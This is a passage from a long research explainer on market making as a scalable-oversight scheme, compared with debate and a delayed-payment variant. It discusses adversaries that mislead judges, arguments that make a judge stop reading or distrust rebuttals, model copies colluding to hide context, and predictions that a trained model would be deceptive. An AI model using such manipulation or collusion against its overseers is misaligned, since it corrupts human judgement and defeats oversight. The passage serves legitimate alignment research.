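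Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, liked the idea of looking for the point where a person stops changing their mind. He wasn't convinced that training would reach such a point, or even that one always exists. Whenever the predictor forecasts the judge's final belief well, the adversary has an incentive to switch to arguments that make the forecast wrong.

Shah thought it likely that for every answer the judge might give, including the true one, the adversary could say something that would lead the judge to a different answer. If so, there would be no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed behaviours that both models would stick to. There might still be a mixed equilibrium, in which the adversary picks its arguments partly at random, but the user would get the true answer only some of the time.

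Shah gave the example of a judge who wants the sum of 100 numbers and can't add them all up. The adversary says it drew two of them at random and got 20 and 30, so it estimates the sum at 25 × 100 = 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest numbers on purpose, and the true sum is about 1,000. If this moves the judge even slightly away from the right answer, the adversary has a reason to say it.

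Hubinger replied that such a trick eventually stops earning a reward if another argument can undo it. Shah answered that this works only if all the arguments fit into the transcript. Hubinger thought the adversary could get around the limit by quoting the predictor's assessment of an argument, but that requires the judge to trust the predictor.

### The coin example

To show what happens when the arguments don't all fit in the transcript, Shah imagined a judge who has to say how many of N coin flips came up heads. Both models can see every coin, but the judge can look at only one at a time, and the transcript has room for t arguments, each revealing one coin. The judge counts every unseen coin as half a head, which is the right expectation if the adversary picks the coins at random. Each revealed coin therefore moves the judge's estimate up by 0.5 for heads or down by 0.5 for tails.

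Shah assumes that N is much larger than t, that the adversary reveals coins at random, and that the predictor has learned to expect this. The predictor knows how every coin landed but not which ones the judge will see, so each revealed coin changes its forecast too. The change is slightly smaller than 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as N goes to infinity.

For example, suppose there are 20 coins, ten of them heads, and the transcript has room for ten. The predictor's first forecast is 10. If the first coin revealed is a head, nine of the remaining 19 are heads, so the next nine reveals will show 9 × 9/19 = 4.26 heads on average. The ten coins that stay hidden count as 5 heads. The new forecast is 1 + 4.26 + 5 = 10.26, a change of 0.26. In general, when half of N coins are heads and the transcript has room for t coins, the first reveal changes the forecast by ½ × (N − t)/(N − 1).

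| Number of coins, with room to reveal ten | Change in the judge's running estimate | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With very many coins, the adversary earns about 0.5 in every round. But it would earn nothing from a predictor that gave the true answer immediately and never changed it. Shah concluded that training would not settle on such a predictor.

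The exchange does not mention that when the evidence is far too long for the transcript, the judge's final belief depends mostly on what the judge assumed at the start. Suppose, in the example, that 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and the adversary reveals ten at random. On average the judge sees six heads, assumes half of the other 990 coins are heads, and ends at 6 + 990/2 = 501. The predictor's best opening forecast is therefore 501, although the true answer is 600 and the predictor can see all the coins. Even an adversary that chose the coins to mislead could only move the judge's estimate to between 495 and 505.

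Shah acknowledged that a judge who used a cleverer rule could avoid the problem, but he did not think it reasonable to assume that people would find such a rule for every question they might want to ask.

### Taking the predictor as given

If N is no larger than t, every coin fits into the transcript, and a judge who sees them all will believe the true count. Shah was less sure about this case, but he suspected that the adversary would learn to sometimes say nothing. The predictor then couldn't be certain what the judge would see, and the adversary would keep earning reward.

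Hubinger objected that this strategy is highly non-myopic, but he agreed that market making "breaks" if the adversary follows it. Shah disagreed that the strategy is non-myopic. If the adversary reveals a random coin with some probability and otherwise stays silent, and the predictor forecasts as well as it can against that behaviour, the adversary expects a reward in every round. An adversary that cared only about the current round would still prefer this to revealing everything and earning zero.

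Shah compared whole policies, each facing a predictor that had adapted to it, while Hubinger wanted an adversary that takes the current predictor as given and chooses only the argument that would change its output most. In his terms, an adversary that also considers how its policy has shaped the predictor's training is counting "acausal" effects and is no longer myopic. He compared the adversary he wanted to an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by what they cause. His concern also applied outside market making, because a model that reasons about acausal effects could be deceptive even if its objective covers only one step.

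Shah then asked how anyone would train such an adversary. Hubinger suggested starting with a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards each step separately. This wouldn't push the adversary away from the behaviour he wanted, but it wouldn't guarantee that behaviour either. He also proposed checks on the model's reasoning, but said it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would work.

Shah guessed that even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration, the training would not produce a predictor that reports the truth about the coins. The adversary's task isn't a well-defined optimisation problem, because the adversary is meant to optimise only for the current round, but its arguments determine what it faces in the next. By contrast, he thought one could prove that debate, as a zero-sum game, converges to its equilibrium under self-play, and he expected a similar proof for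 amplification by imitation on the coin problem.

### A game with one coin

A smaller game, not taken from Shah or Hubinger, shows how much the restriction to causal effects achieves. The judge is asked whether a coin landed heads, which it did. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the adversary either shows the judge the coin or says nothing. The judge's final probability of heads is 1 if the judge has seen the coin and 0.5 otherwise.

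Suppose there is only one round. If the adversary will show the coin, the correct forecast is 1, but against that forecast the adversary earns nothing by showing the coin and 0.5 by staying silent. If the adversary will stay silent, the correct forecast is 0.5, but against that forecast it earns 0.5 by showing the coin and nothing by staying silent. Either way, the adversary does better by switching, even though it treats the predictor as fixed. The two are in equilibrium only if the adversary shows the coin half the time and the predictor forecasts 0.75, in which case showing the coin and staying silent both earn 0.25.

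More rounds bring the opening forecast much closer to the truth, which is 1. With two rounds, staying silent in the first leads to the one-round game, where the forecast is 0.75. The balanced opening forecast is halfway between 0.75 and 1, at 0.875. Each extra round halves the remaining error, so with t rounds the opening forecast is 1 − 1/2ᵗ⁺¹. It never quite reaches 1, but the error soon becomes too small to matter. With ten rounds, the forecast is 0.9995.

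Hubinger's restriction works well when the transcript has plenty of spare room, but it doesn't help in Shah's original case, where there are far more coins than rounds. In the last round, a predictor that expects a head is off by a full point if the adversary shows a tail, and vice versa. The only equilibrium is an even chance of each, which gives the adversary a score of 0.5. The same holds in every earlier round, because the adversary always has another head or tail to show.

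Even if a balance exists, training may not find it. If the adversary shows the coin too often, the predictor raises its forecast, which makes silence more rewarding for the adversary. The adversary then becomes silent too often, the predictor lowers its forecast, and showing the coin becomes more rewarding again. The two models can circle the balance indefinitely. Developers could average the predictor over many stages of training to reduce the swings, but on real questions they wouldn't know where the balance lies, so they would have trouble telling whether this had worked.

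### Falsehoods that survive every rebuttal

Shah credits another commenter, Ofer, with the worry that a judge who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. This problem would remain even if the training worked perfectly. According to Shah, the model would at best predict what the judge would think after reading the most relevant arguments that fit into the transcript. He expected slightly worse in practice, because the adversary looks for the arguments that are most persuasive in a particular direction.

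Hubinger also asked whether the judge's answer at convergence would be good, supposing developers had a model that gives exactly that answer. He wrote that "even then I'm not sure". A judge might find some incorrect arguments more persuasive than any correct one, even after hearing every possible rebuttal. He thought market making would probably do better than debate here, because it isn't limited to two sides, but he didn't believe this very strongly. The main attraction for him was that market making might achieve roughly what debate does while being more compatible with myopia.

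The earlier bridge example could produce such a falsehood. Suppose the adversary argues that the bridge must be strong because it has carried heavy traffic for 60 years. The rebuttal is that steel weakens under repeated loading, so 60 years of traffic may be a reason for concern. If the judge understands the rebuttal but still finds the long record more convincing, nothing in the training corrects the mistake, and a better predictor only reproduces it more accurately.

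It is hard to say how common such falsehoods are. They should be rare when the judge can check each step of the rebuttal. They are more likely when the judge has to weigh two considerations by intuition, or when the false argument appeals to something the judge already believes. Market making is meant partly for these harder questions, because people can settle the easier ones without it.

### Arguments that stop the judge from reading

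One commenter described an exploit that works even without a falsehood that can withstand later arguments. The adversary's first argument would move the judge to a belief as far as possible from the predictor's opening forecast and persuade the judge not to read anything further. No later argument could then change the judge's belief, so the predictor would forecast that belief from then on, and the adversary would earn the largest reward available for that round.

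In the record of the run, this looks like success because the prediction jumped once and then stopped changing, just as it would after a decisive and correct argument. A stopping rule based on convergence would end the loop, and the wrong belief would become the training target. The commenter later added that the problem seems to apply to debate as well.

In a more dramatic version of the idea, a model prints "Run out of the room!" The judge runs out and never reads the reply, so the output is stable. Another reader objected that the adversary doesn't speak to the judge while the loop is running. The answer was that the judge doesn't actually have to leave. If the predictor forecasts that the judge would leave, its prediction will already have settled.

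Developers could require the judge to read the whole transcript and test them on it. This would stop the adversary from persuading the judge to quit reading, but an argument can still make a judge who reads every word disregard the rest. For example, the adversary could warn that a dishonest source wrote the rest of the transcript and that its arguments will sound especially reasonable. A judge who believes this will discount a good rebuttal because it sounds reasonable. A later argument could expose the warning as a trick, but the judge has a reason to distrust that too. The arguments then fit into the transcript and the prediction is stable, but only because the judge has stopped responding to evidence.

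### Questions that take centuries to settle

Another commenter asked what would happen if an educated person in 1690 used the system to ask whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have discussed this for more than three centuries without reaching a reflective equilibrium. For example, they still don't fully understand when it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading wildly where speech is free. No judge in training could have read enough to settle such a question, so the predictor would have to extrapolate from questions that settle much faster.

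Hubinger said he couldn't really answer, because it depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows. He thought the best available method was to work out which model is the simplest that fits the training data, and how that model would behave on a new question. He found the results discouraging, because for most training schemes of this kind they suggest that developers would get a deceptive model, or at least not the one they intended. Overseeing the model's reasoning during training might still prevent this.

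The commenter then made the difficulty more precise by supposing that every training question settles within some number of rounds. One predictor forecasts the judge's belief at convergence, however long that takes. Another forecasts the belief after a fixed number of rounds, larger than in any training run. The two give the same answers in training, so their losses are identical and further training on the same questions would not reveal the difference, but they could disagree completely about liberal democracy. Hubinger called the second predictor an inner alignment failure, although he agreed that the distinction is murky.

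Such a question might also come up when there is little time to decide. The commenter's examples were whether to join a proposed AI-based system of government, and how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that tries to extort most of humanity's resources. Hubinger guessed that a system built by scaling up the methods of 2020 would try to deceive its users. If it didn't, he thought it would probably pursue some odd proxy. And if it did try to report the judge's belief after some number of rounds, he expected it to use something like an average over run lengths, with longer runs counting for exponentially less.

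Suppose the predictor behaves as though every run had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The average run would then last ten rounds, and fewer than one in 30,000 would last longer than 100. If a question needs 1,000 rounds of argument, the averaged forecast would consist almost entirely of what the judge thinks near the beginning. The person in 1690 would receive a seventeenth-century opinion, with no sign that it was provisional.

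Hubinger's preferred response was to avoid irreversible decisions while people are still working things out, though he recognised that this might not be possible. He also hoped that more capable systems would give better advice, provided that developers could get them to report honestly what they know.

### What judges do when they hear both sides

Experiments can partly answer how often persuasion leads away from the truth, and the recent evidence comes from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19, on which they already held differing beliefs. Some heard two models argue for opposite answers. Others heard one model argue unopposed for one answer, a setup called consultancy. The experiment measured accuracy, changes of belief, and confidence before and after. Debate shifted confidence towards the truth more than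 consultancy did, and it caused fewer harmful reversals of belief. The effects varied with the judges' initial beliefs and how strongly they held them.

This supports one part of the case for market making. Consultancy resembles a run that ends after the first argument, and debate is closer to one where the adversary then attacks its own argument. Hearing the reply seems to help judges. But human judges in the debate setting were right only 70.1% of the time, so many still held a false belief after hearing both sides.

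When a predictor learns from such judges, their random individual errors cancel out in its forecasts, but errors that most of them share remain. Suppose the judges are right 70% of the time on average. If 70% of them are right on every claim, a perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7 each time, and a user who always picks the likelier answer is never wrong. If instead all the judges are right about the same 70% of claims and wrong about the rest, the predictor is confidently wrong about 30% of claims.

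The experiment also used language models as judges, with personas that matched particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than the corresponding humans. The higher accuracy is useful to a team that wants correct answers, but in market making it would count as a forecasting error, because the predictor is supposed to reproduce what the human judge will believe, mistakes included. Language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19, so the result may not carry over to questions that nobody has answered.

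An argument's persuasiveness also depends on things other than its truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed, then had them argue in debates and consultancies. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which favours the truth when those beliefs are correct and works against it when they are wrong. Yet in direct comparisons, arguments against a model's own beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality, so the higher-rated argument isn't necessarily the more persuasive one.

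When the debaters spoke in turn, the second one had an advantage. This matters for market making because if a judge is swayed by whoever speaks last, the judge's belief "after hearing every argument" depends on the order of the arguments. Developers could test for this by giving several judges the same arguments in different orders. If the judges' answers differed widely, a settled prediction would partly depend on where the loop stopped.

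The models also tended to favour positions the judge already held. The adversary in market making has less incentive to do this, since it gets no reward for confirming the predictor's forecast of what the judge will believe.

Who the judge is also matters, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In its single-judge debates, two models defended opposing statements for three rounds, under instructions to use both logic and persuasive rhetoric and never to concede. Human judges corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models did not. Since every run of market making needs a human to read the whole transcript, developers will be tempted to use a cheaper model instead. If that model is too weak to correct itself, the predictor will learn to forecast its uncorrected mistakes.

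## An alternative payment: what each argument proved to be worth

In *AI safety via market making*, the adversary receives its reward as soon as the prediction moves, and keeps it even if the next argument shows that the move was a mistake. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise market making from forecasts to decisions of any kind, and would delay the reward. In their scheme, copies of one model take turns adding information until none has more to add. Each copy then receives a reward equal to what its contribution turned out to be worth to the judge.

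### A claim without its context

The case for delaying payment starts with a judge who must state the probability of an event and will receive a logarithmic score. The judge's initial estimate is 0.1. A seller of information has a persuasive claim that would raise it to 0.4 and context that would then lower it to 0.2. The judge would forecast better after hearing both.

Suppose the seller's pay is the improvement that the judge expects immediately after hearing the information. The judge uses the new probabilities to work out what the old and new forecasts would score on average, and the seller earns the difference. For the claim alone, this is

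0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.311.

For the claim and the context together, it is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044.

The seller therefore earns seven times as much by leaving out the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh discuss the example using a simpler measure, the judge's gain if the event happens, which is log 0.4 − log 0.1 without the context and log 0.2 − log 0.1 with it. By that measure, the seller earns only twice as much by leaving out the context.

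The expected gain equals the KL divergence that Hubinger uses for open questions, so an adversary in market making would also open with the bare claim if the predictor took it at face value. This does less harm there because the adversary would earn 0.092 in the next round by adding the context. Under ordinary RLHF, a person who rates a single answer never sees the added context.

The example also assumes that the judge doesn't wonder why the context is missing. In the paper's numbers, the context could have been favourable and raised the probability to 0.5, and the seller would then have shown it. A judge who knew this could infer from the seller's silence that the context was unfavourable, and move straight to 0.2. The judge in the paper updates only on the items themselves, which is probably realistic when the judge has little idea what the model knows.

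### Paying at the end of the run

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their alternative the marginal value mechanism. After each item, someone records the decision that the judge would make with the information so far. At the end of the run, the judge looks back, with everything now known, and estimates how much better or worse each decision was than the one before it. If xₙ is the decision after n items and U(x) measures how well decision x works out, copy n earns

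E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | everything heard] − the price of item n.

The price can represent any burden an item imposes. In the fact-checking example, with prices set to zero, a copy that gives the bare claim earns −0.047 once another copy has added the context. The copy that adds the context earns 0.092, and a copy that gives both at once earns 0.044. Silence earns zero, so a copy now does worse by giving the misleading claim without its context than by saying nothing.

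For a yes-or-no forecast with a logarithmic score and no prices, the payment is

p\* ln(pₙ/pₙ₋₁) + (1 − p\*) ln((1 − pₙ)/(1 − pₙ₋₁)),

where p\* is the judge's final belief. The earlier bridge run shows how this differs from immediate payment, if the predictor's forecasts stand in for the judge's decisions along the way:

| Argument | Prediction | Distance moved | KL divergence | Worth at the end |
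|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design weight | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.149 | −0.582 |
| Corrosion | 0.85 → 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.766 | +0.766 |
| Half-empty buses | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| **Total** | | **0.82** | **0.916** | **0.183** |

The argument about design weight is true, but its reward is negative because it moved the forecast away from the judge's final belief. The corrosion argument gets the same reward as under the KL divergence because it moved the forecast exactly to that belief.

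Each figure in the last column is also the amount by which the argument reduced the predictor's loss. The total therefore depends only on the first prediction, the last prediction and the judge's final belief, so the adversary gets no extra reward for splitting the evidence into smaller pieces. If it moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 and back, its total reward is zero. Unlike with the KL divergence, this holds even if the predictor is badly calibrated, which deals with the problem that led Christiano to give up on Grace's scheme.

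The disadvantage is that an argument's reward now depends on what comes after it, whereas Hubinger wanted an adversary that considers only the current round. Each copy in the new scheme speaks only once, but to choose a good argument it has to predict how others will reply.

The new scheme also requires more work from the judge. It has no predictor, so in a run with three arguments the judge must make a decision at the start and another after each argument, whereas market making needs only the judge's final belief. For open decisions, the judge must also quantify how much better one choice is than another, such as closing the bridge rather than repairing it. Developers could train a predictor to supply the intermediate decisions, as in market making. However, the model they are trying to align is the one that makes the arguments, which Hubinger would discard.

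### The same payment in prediction markets

Economists had already used this kind of payment for forecasts. Under the market scoring rule that Hanson described in 2003, anyone can replace the market's current forecast with their own. Once people know the outcome, each forecaster earns their forecast's score minus the score of the forecast they replaced. A forecaster who makes the market less accurate therefore has to pay. The sponsor's total cost depends on how much better the last forecast is than the first, however many people took part.

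Hanson's rule needs an outcome that people can eventually verify. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with the last forecast, on the grounds that the last forecaster has seen all the others and knows the most. With the judge's final belief in place of that forecast, the paper's formula gives exactly the figures in the table's last column.

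Srinivasan and colleagues also worked out when forecasters would be honest under this rule. A forecaster can influence the later forecast that determines their own pay. Two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones that agree, so exaggerating can be profitable if the last forecaster follows. They therefore give the market a fixed probability of ending after each forecast, and pay the last few participants a flat fee. This means that several other people forecast after anyone whose pay depends on the last forecast.

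Each of those people brings new evidence, which gradually reduces the influence of any one forecast. The paper bounds the gap between what a forecaster believes and what they expect the last forecaster to say. If every forecaster has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, the bound is about 0.20 with ten later clues and about 0.006 with fifty. With enough later clues, honest forecasting is strictly the best strategy.

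This guarantee requires the clues to be independent given the true answer. It doesn't carry over to copies of one model, because Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that all the copies have the same information. A later copy can add what an earlier one left out, but it has no evidence of its own and presumably shares the first copy's blind spots.

### What the first copy says

The main theoretical result describes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which, at every point in the run, the copy about to speak does what is best for itself, given how later copies will respond. In such an equilibrium, the first copy gives one item that no later copy can profitably undercut, and all the other copies stay silent. If there are several such items, the first copy gives the one that the judge values most after hearing it.

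A later item extends an earlier one if the judge, having heard both, thinks the later one was worth its price. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call an item "inextensible" if nothing extends it, or if every extension has a profitable reply that leaves the discussion inextensible again. In the fact-checking example, the bare claim is not inextensible, because the context extends it and has no reply. The claim and the context together are inextensible, so the first copy gives both.

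The printed definition has a mistake. It counts an item as an extension if its value is zero or more, but silence has a value of zero, so silence would extend every item and no item could be inextensible. Requiring a value above zero fixes this.

The proof is a sketch, and it skips two steps. First, it assumes that a copy will stay silent if another copy could counter its item, but an item can still profit after being countered. Suppose an item moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, and a reply brings it back to 0.8, where it stays. The item still earns 0.148, because it moved the forecast closer to the final belief. Second, the proof concludes that the first item must be inextensible because otherwise the second copy would have something profitable to say. That isn't a contradiction unless the first copy does worse by leaving the second copy something to say, which the proof doesn't show.

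An argument that is not in the paper can probably close both gaps, because the payments add up. If the second copy could profit by adding an item, the first copy could have included that item in its own message and earned that profit too. The first copy therefore never leaves a profitable item for the second.

If the opening item is inextensible, any item that extends it must lose money once the best reply comes, so the second copy does better to stay silent. To see why, suppose a second item would still make money after that reply. The second copy could then give its item and the reply together, which in the numerical example would earn 0.148 + 0.044, or about 0.193, and nobody could profitably add anything. But that would mean the opening item wasn't inextensible, which contradicts the assumption.

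This repair assumes that the supply of items is finite and that a copy can combine items for the sum of their prices. It also assumes that the judge reacts the same way whether the items arrive together or separately, as an ideal reasoner would but people often don't.

### When the truth costs too much to defend

The equilibrium does not guarantee that the judge makes the right decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample with two choices, where the better choice is worth 1 and the other 0. Applied to the bridge, the judge must decide whether to let the new buses use it, and at first thinks not. The design papers suggest that the bridge can carry them. An inspection report refutes this, and a full survey of the steel refutes the inspection report. Given everything the model knows, the buses should run. The design papers and the inspection report cost almost nothing, but the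 survey costs 100.

No copy will provide the survey, because doing so costs 100 and improves the decision by only 1. A second copy can therefore safely provide the inspection report and earn about 1. If the first copy had provided the design papers, it would then lose about 1. The first copy predicts this and provides nothing, so the judge keeps the buses off the bridge. The judge would have done best with the design papers alone, which cost little and lead to the right decision.

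A survey that cost 2 instead of 100 would have the same effect, because correcting the decision is worth only 1. If the survey cost 0.5, a third copy would profit from providing it, so the second copy would stay silent and the first could safely give the design papers. In this example, the judge never loses more than the survey costs.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that something similar holds in general. The first copy's item, valued with everything the model knows, would then fall short of the best possible item by at most some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. They have not proved this, and they leave open how to measure the cost when a defence takes several steps. They also suggest comparing oversight schemes by the size of this shortfall.

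Even if someone proves the bound, it will be reassuring only when defending the truth takes little effort. A false claim about a bridge might take one sentence to make and a year of measurements to refute. Having the model hand over everything it knows would not solve this, because no judge could read it all. The paper treats the effort of doing so as infinite.

### The ideal judge and the missing experiment

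The theory assumes that the judge is Bayesian, updating their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and that the judge and all the copies start from the same probabilities. A false statement then does limited damage, because the judge treats it as evidence about what the model would say and already knows how often the model would say it if it were false. People supervising a more capable model don't know this, which is a large part of why they need help. The theory also doesn't cover arguments that persuade the judge to stop reading.

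The number of speakers must also be unlimited. If only one copy could speak in the fact-checking example, it would give the bare claim and earn 0.311. Any fixed number of copies might collude, since together they earn 0.311 if nobody mentions the context and only 0.044 if someone does. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect that collusion would fail if another copy could always join in, because the newcomer could earn 0.092 by revealing the context. However, they end the run when a copy expects to gain nothing by speaking, so a colluding copy could end it early by staying silent. To prevent this, developers would have to keep asking fresh copies. They would also need experiments to find out whether copies of the same model undercut one another in practice.

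The paper reports no training run. Its working software is a server for a different mechanism, which helps people buy information. That mechanism builds on the Information Bazaar, a 2024 design by Martin Weiss and colleagues in which a language model inspects information for a buyer before deciding whether to pay for it. In the new version, the model can buy further information to help it decide, and it retains that information when it returns to the original decision.

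This memory is useful, for example, to a buyer choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One piece of information on offer is that legumes are toxic, and another is that rice is unhealthy. A third, meant to help the buyer choose between the first two, is that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who forgets the third before choosing a meal will settle for rice, even though boiled legumes are better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideal buyer would expect to do at least as well with their protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information. They consider it unsuitable for training, where a model has to use computation to generate each piece of information instead of looking it up.

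Sudhir lists reinforcement learning from this kind of market feedback as a current project, but gives no results. Software that Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery released with *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) may be able to test such a scheme. It compares how well different oversight methods favour truth-telling over deception, and they demonstrated it on debate.

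## Comparison with debate

In both debate and market making, a person reads arguments written by models and then gives a verdict. A debate judge says which model won, while a market-making judge says what the answer is. Most other differences between the schemes follow from this one.

### The parts side by side

| | Debate | Market making |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Two debaters, usually copies of one model | A predictor and an adversary |
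| What earns reward | Beating the other debater | For the predictor, forecasting the judge's final belief; for the adversary, moving the forecast |
| Judge's task | Pick the debater who gave the most useful true information | State a probability or write an answer |
| What the user receives | A debater's opening answer | A forecast of the judge's answer |

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But a debater who later changes answers loses. In their holiday example, if Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii instead, she concedes that Bob's choice of Bali beat Alaska. The adversary in market making does not have to defend one answer, so it could propose Hawaii in the third round and earn a reward if the forecast moved.

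Irving and colleagues considered a variant of debate that comes close to this, with a new pair of debaters at every step. A debater would then have no reason to defend a false statement by an earlier debater on the same side. But the judge would have to rate statements in the middle of an argument. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. Market making avoids this problem because the judge gives only one verdict, at the end, and changes in the forecast determine the reward for each argument.

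The schemes also deploy different models. Debate deploys a model that learned to persuade a judge, while market making discards its persuader, the adversary, and keeps the predictor. But the predictor has still learned to forecast what people believe after hearing a skilled persuader. Both schemes rely on an equilibrium of incentives, and the adversary gets more reward when it is more persuasive, so Gho and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe market making as replacing a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives.

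### Two positions or all of them

Hubinger was attracted to market making mainly by its compatibility with per-step myopia, but he also thought it had an advantage on open questions. According to *AI safety via market making*, debate training finds what the judge would think after hearing the two most convincing positions, whereas market making should account for every potentially convincing position. He concluded that market making should be at least as outer aligned as debate, and at least as useful.

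The holiday example makes this advantage look smaller. Suppose there are 50 destinations and the judge can compare any two of them. Alice has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob can name a better one and win. The judge hears about only two destinations, but the debate still takes the other 48 into account because Bob could have named any of them.

This reasoning holds only if the judge's comparisons form a consistent ranking. Suppose instead that the judge prefers Bali to Alaska because it is warmer, Hawaii to Bali because it needs no passport, and Alaska to Hawaii because it is cheaper. Whichever destination Alice names, Bob can name one the judge likes better. Market making, unlike a two-sided debate, lets the judge hear the case for all three. The judge might then notice that these preferences are circular and decide how much warmth, paperwork and price matter.

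There is a similar difference even when a question has only two possible answers. A debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater can win by refuting any one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that many judgements require combining several lines of evidence. They suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge one part of the summary. This works if the parts combine in a simple way, like numbers in a sum, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that it works in general. A market-making judge can read about the bridge's design, its corrosion and the weight of the buses, and consider them together.

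These arguments all have to fit in the transcript. Suppose it has room for eight, and the judge needs four to assess a destination fairly: a case for it, an objection, a reply and a further objection. The judge can then assess two destinations, the same number as in a debate. Assessing all 50 would take 200 arguments. The advantage Hubinger claims is therefore plausible for questions with a handful of serious answers that are easy to explain, but it disappears when there are many answers or each one needs a long defence.

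### Picking a winner or finding the answer

Shah thought that market making would do worse than debate if the transcript were limited, because a debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, while a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments.

His example is adding up a list of, say, 1,024 numbers when each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. Both models can see and add up the whole list, but the judge can add only two numbers at a time.

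In debate, Alice claims a total for the whole list and a total for each half. The judge checks that the two half totals add up to the overall total. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, and so on. After ten halvings, the disagreement is about a single number, which the judge can look up to see who was right.

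In plain market making, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's total for half the list. Repeated halving could expose a mistake in that total, which would be enough to decide against a debater, but the judge would still not know the correct total. To learn it, the judge has to follow the addition of the entire list.

| Numbers in the list | Halvings in debate | Additions in plain market making |
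|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

If the transcript had room for only ten additions, the judge would learn the sum of 11 numbers and have to guess the other 1,013. A good predictor would then forecast that guess. Shah concluded that market making gives worse answers than debate when the transcripts are equally long, and takes more resources to train when its transcripts are long enough to give equally good answers. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves. This works only if the judge has reason to trust those totals.

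Addition is an unusually favourable case for debate, because the task splits cleanly and both models can easily work out every subtotal. It is much less clear how to split a question such as whether to close a bridge. Irving and colleagues also pointed out that a debate about the average of a large data set needs a way to name ever smaller subsets that the judge can understand.

### NP and PSPACE

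Shah summed up the difference using two classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, finding out whether a large sudoku has a solution may take a very long time, but checking a completed grid is easy.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The computer can explore one line of play, erase it and explore the next, so it needs little memory even if the number of lines is enormous. "Short", "quickly" and "reasonable" here mean that the length, time or memory required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's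 size. Every NP problem is also in PSPACE, and researchers believe that PSPACE contains many harder ones.

Shah matched market making with NP because the adversary has to find a short set of arguments from which the judge can verify the answer. Irving and colleagues matched debate with PSPACE by proving that perfect play in a suitable debate can solve any PSPACE problem, even if the judge can make only quick checks. As in a board game, Alice wins if she has a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge can decide.

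"AI safety via debate" matches NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, where one model gives an answer and a person checks it. If Shah is right that plain market making only reaches NP, it can't settle any harder class of question than reinforcement learning can, despite its extra model and rounds of argument.

Irving and colleagues stressed that the complexity classes are only an analogy, and they did not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who follows a fixed program. It helps show what a scheme could achieve with a limited judge under ideal conditions, but not how often a real judge will believe a bad argument.

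### Why debate has a convergence argument

Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the two players have a finite number of strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, although the players may have to choose their strategies partly at random. A player gets the same average reward in every equilibrium, so it matters less which one training finds. If each player learns to do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight, their average behaviour over training approaches an equilibrium. This is why Shah expected that someone could prove convergence for debate.

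In market making, one argument can benefit both models. In the earlier bridge run, the argument about corrosion earned the adversary its largest reward and also cut the predictor's loss by more than half. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the theorems about zero-sum games don't apply. Training might still converge, but developers would need another reason to expect it to.

Debate's advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. Two programs learning rock-paper-scissors against each other can cycle through the moves forever, even as their averages settle at a third for each move. Developers who stop training get the programs' current strategies, not their averages. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory under which self-play between neural networks should settle on the best strategy. They worried that both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a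 version that had started lying again. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

Convergence to equilibrium also does not make the judge better at evaluating arguments. If people find a false argument more convincing than its rebuttal, a debater at equilibrium should use the false argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

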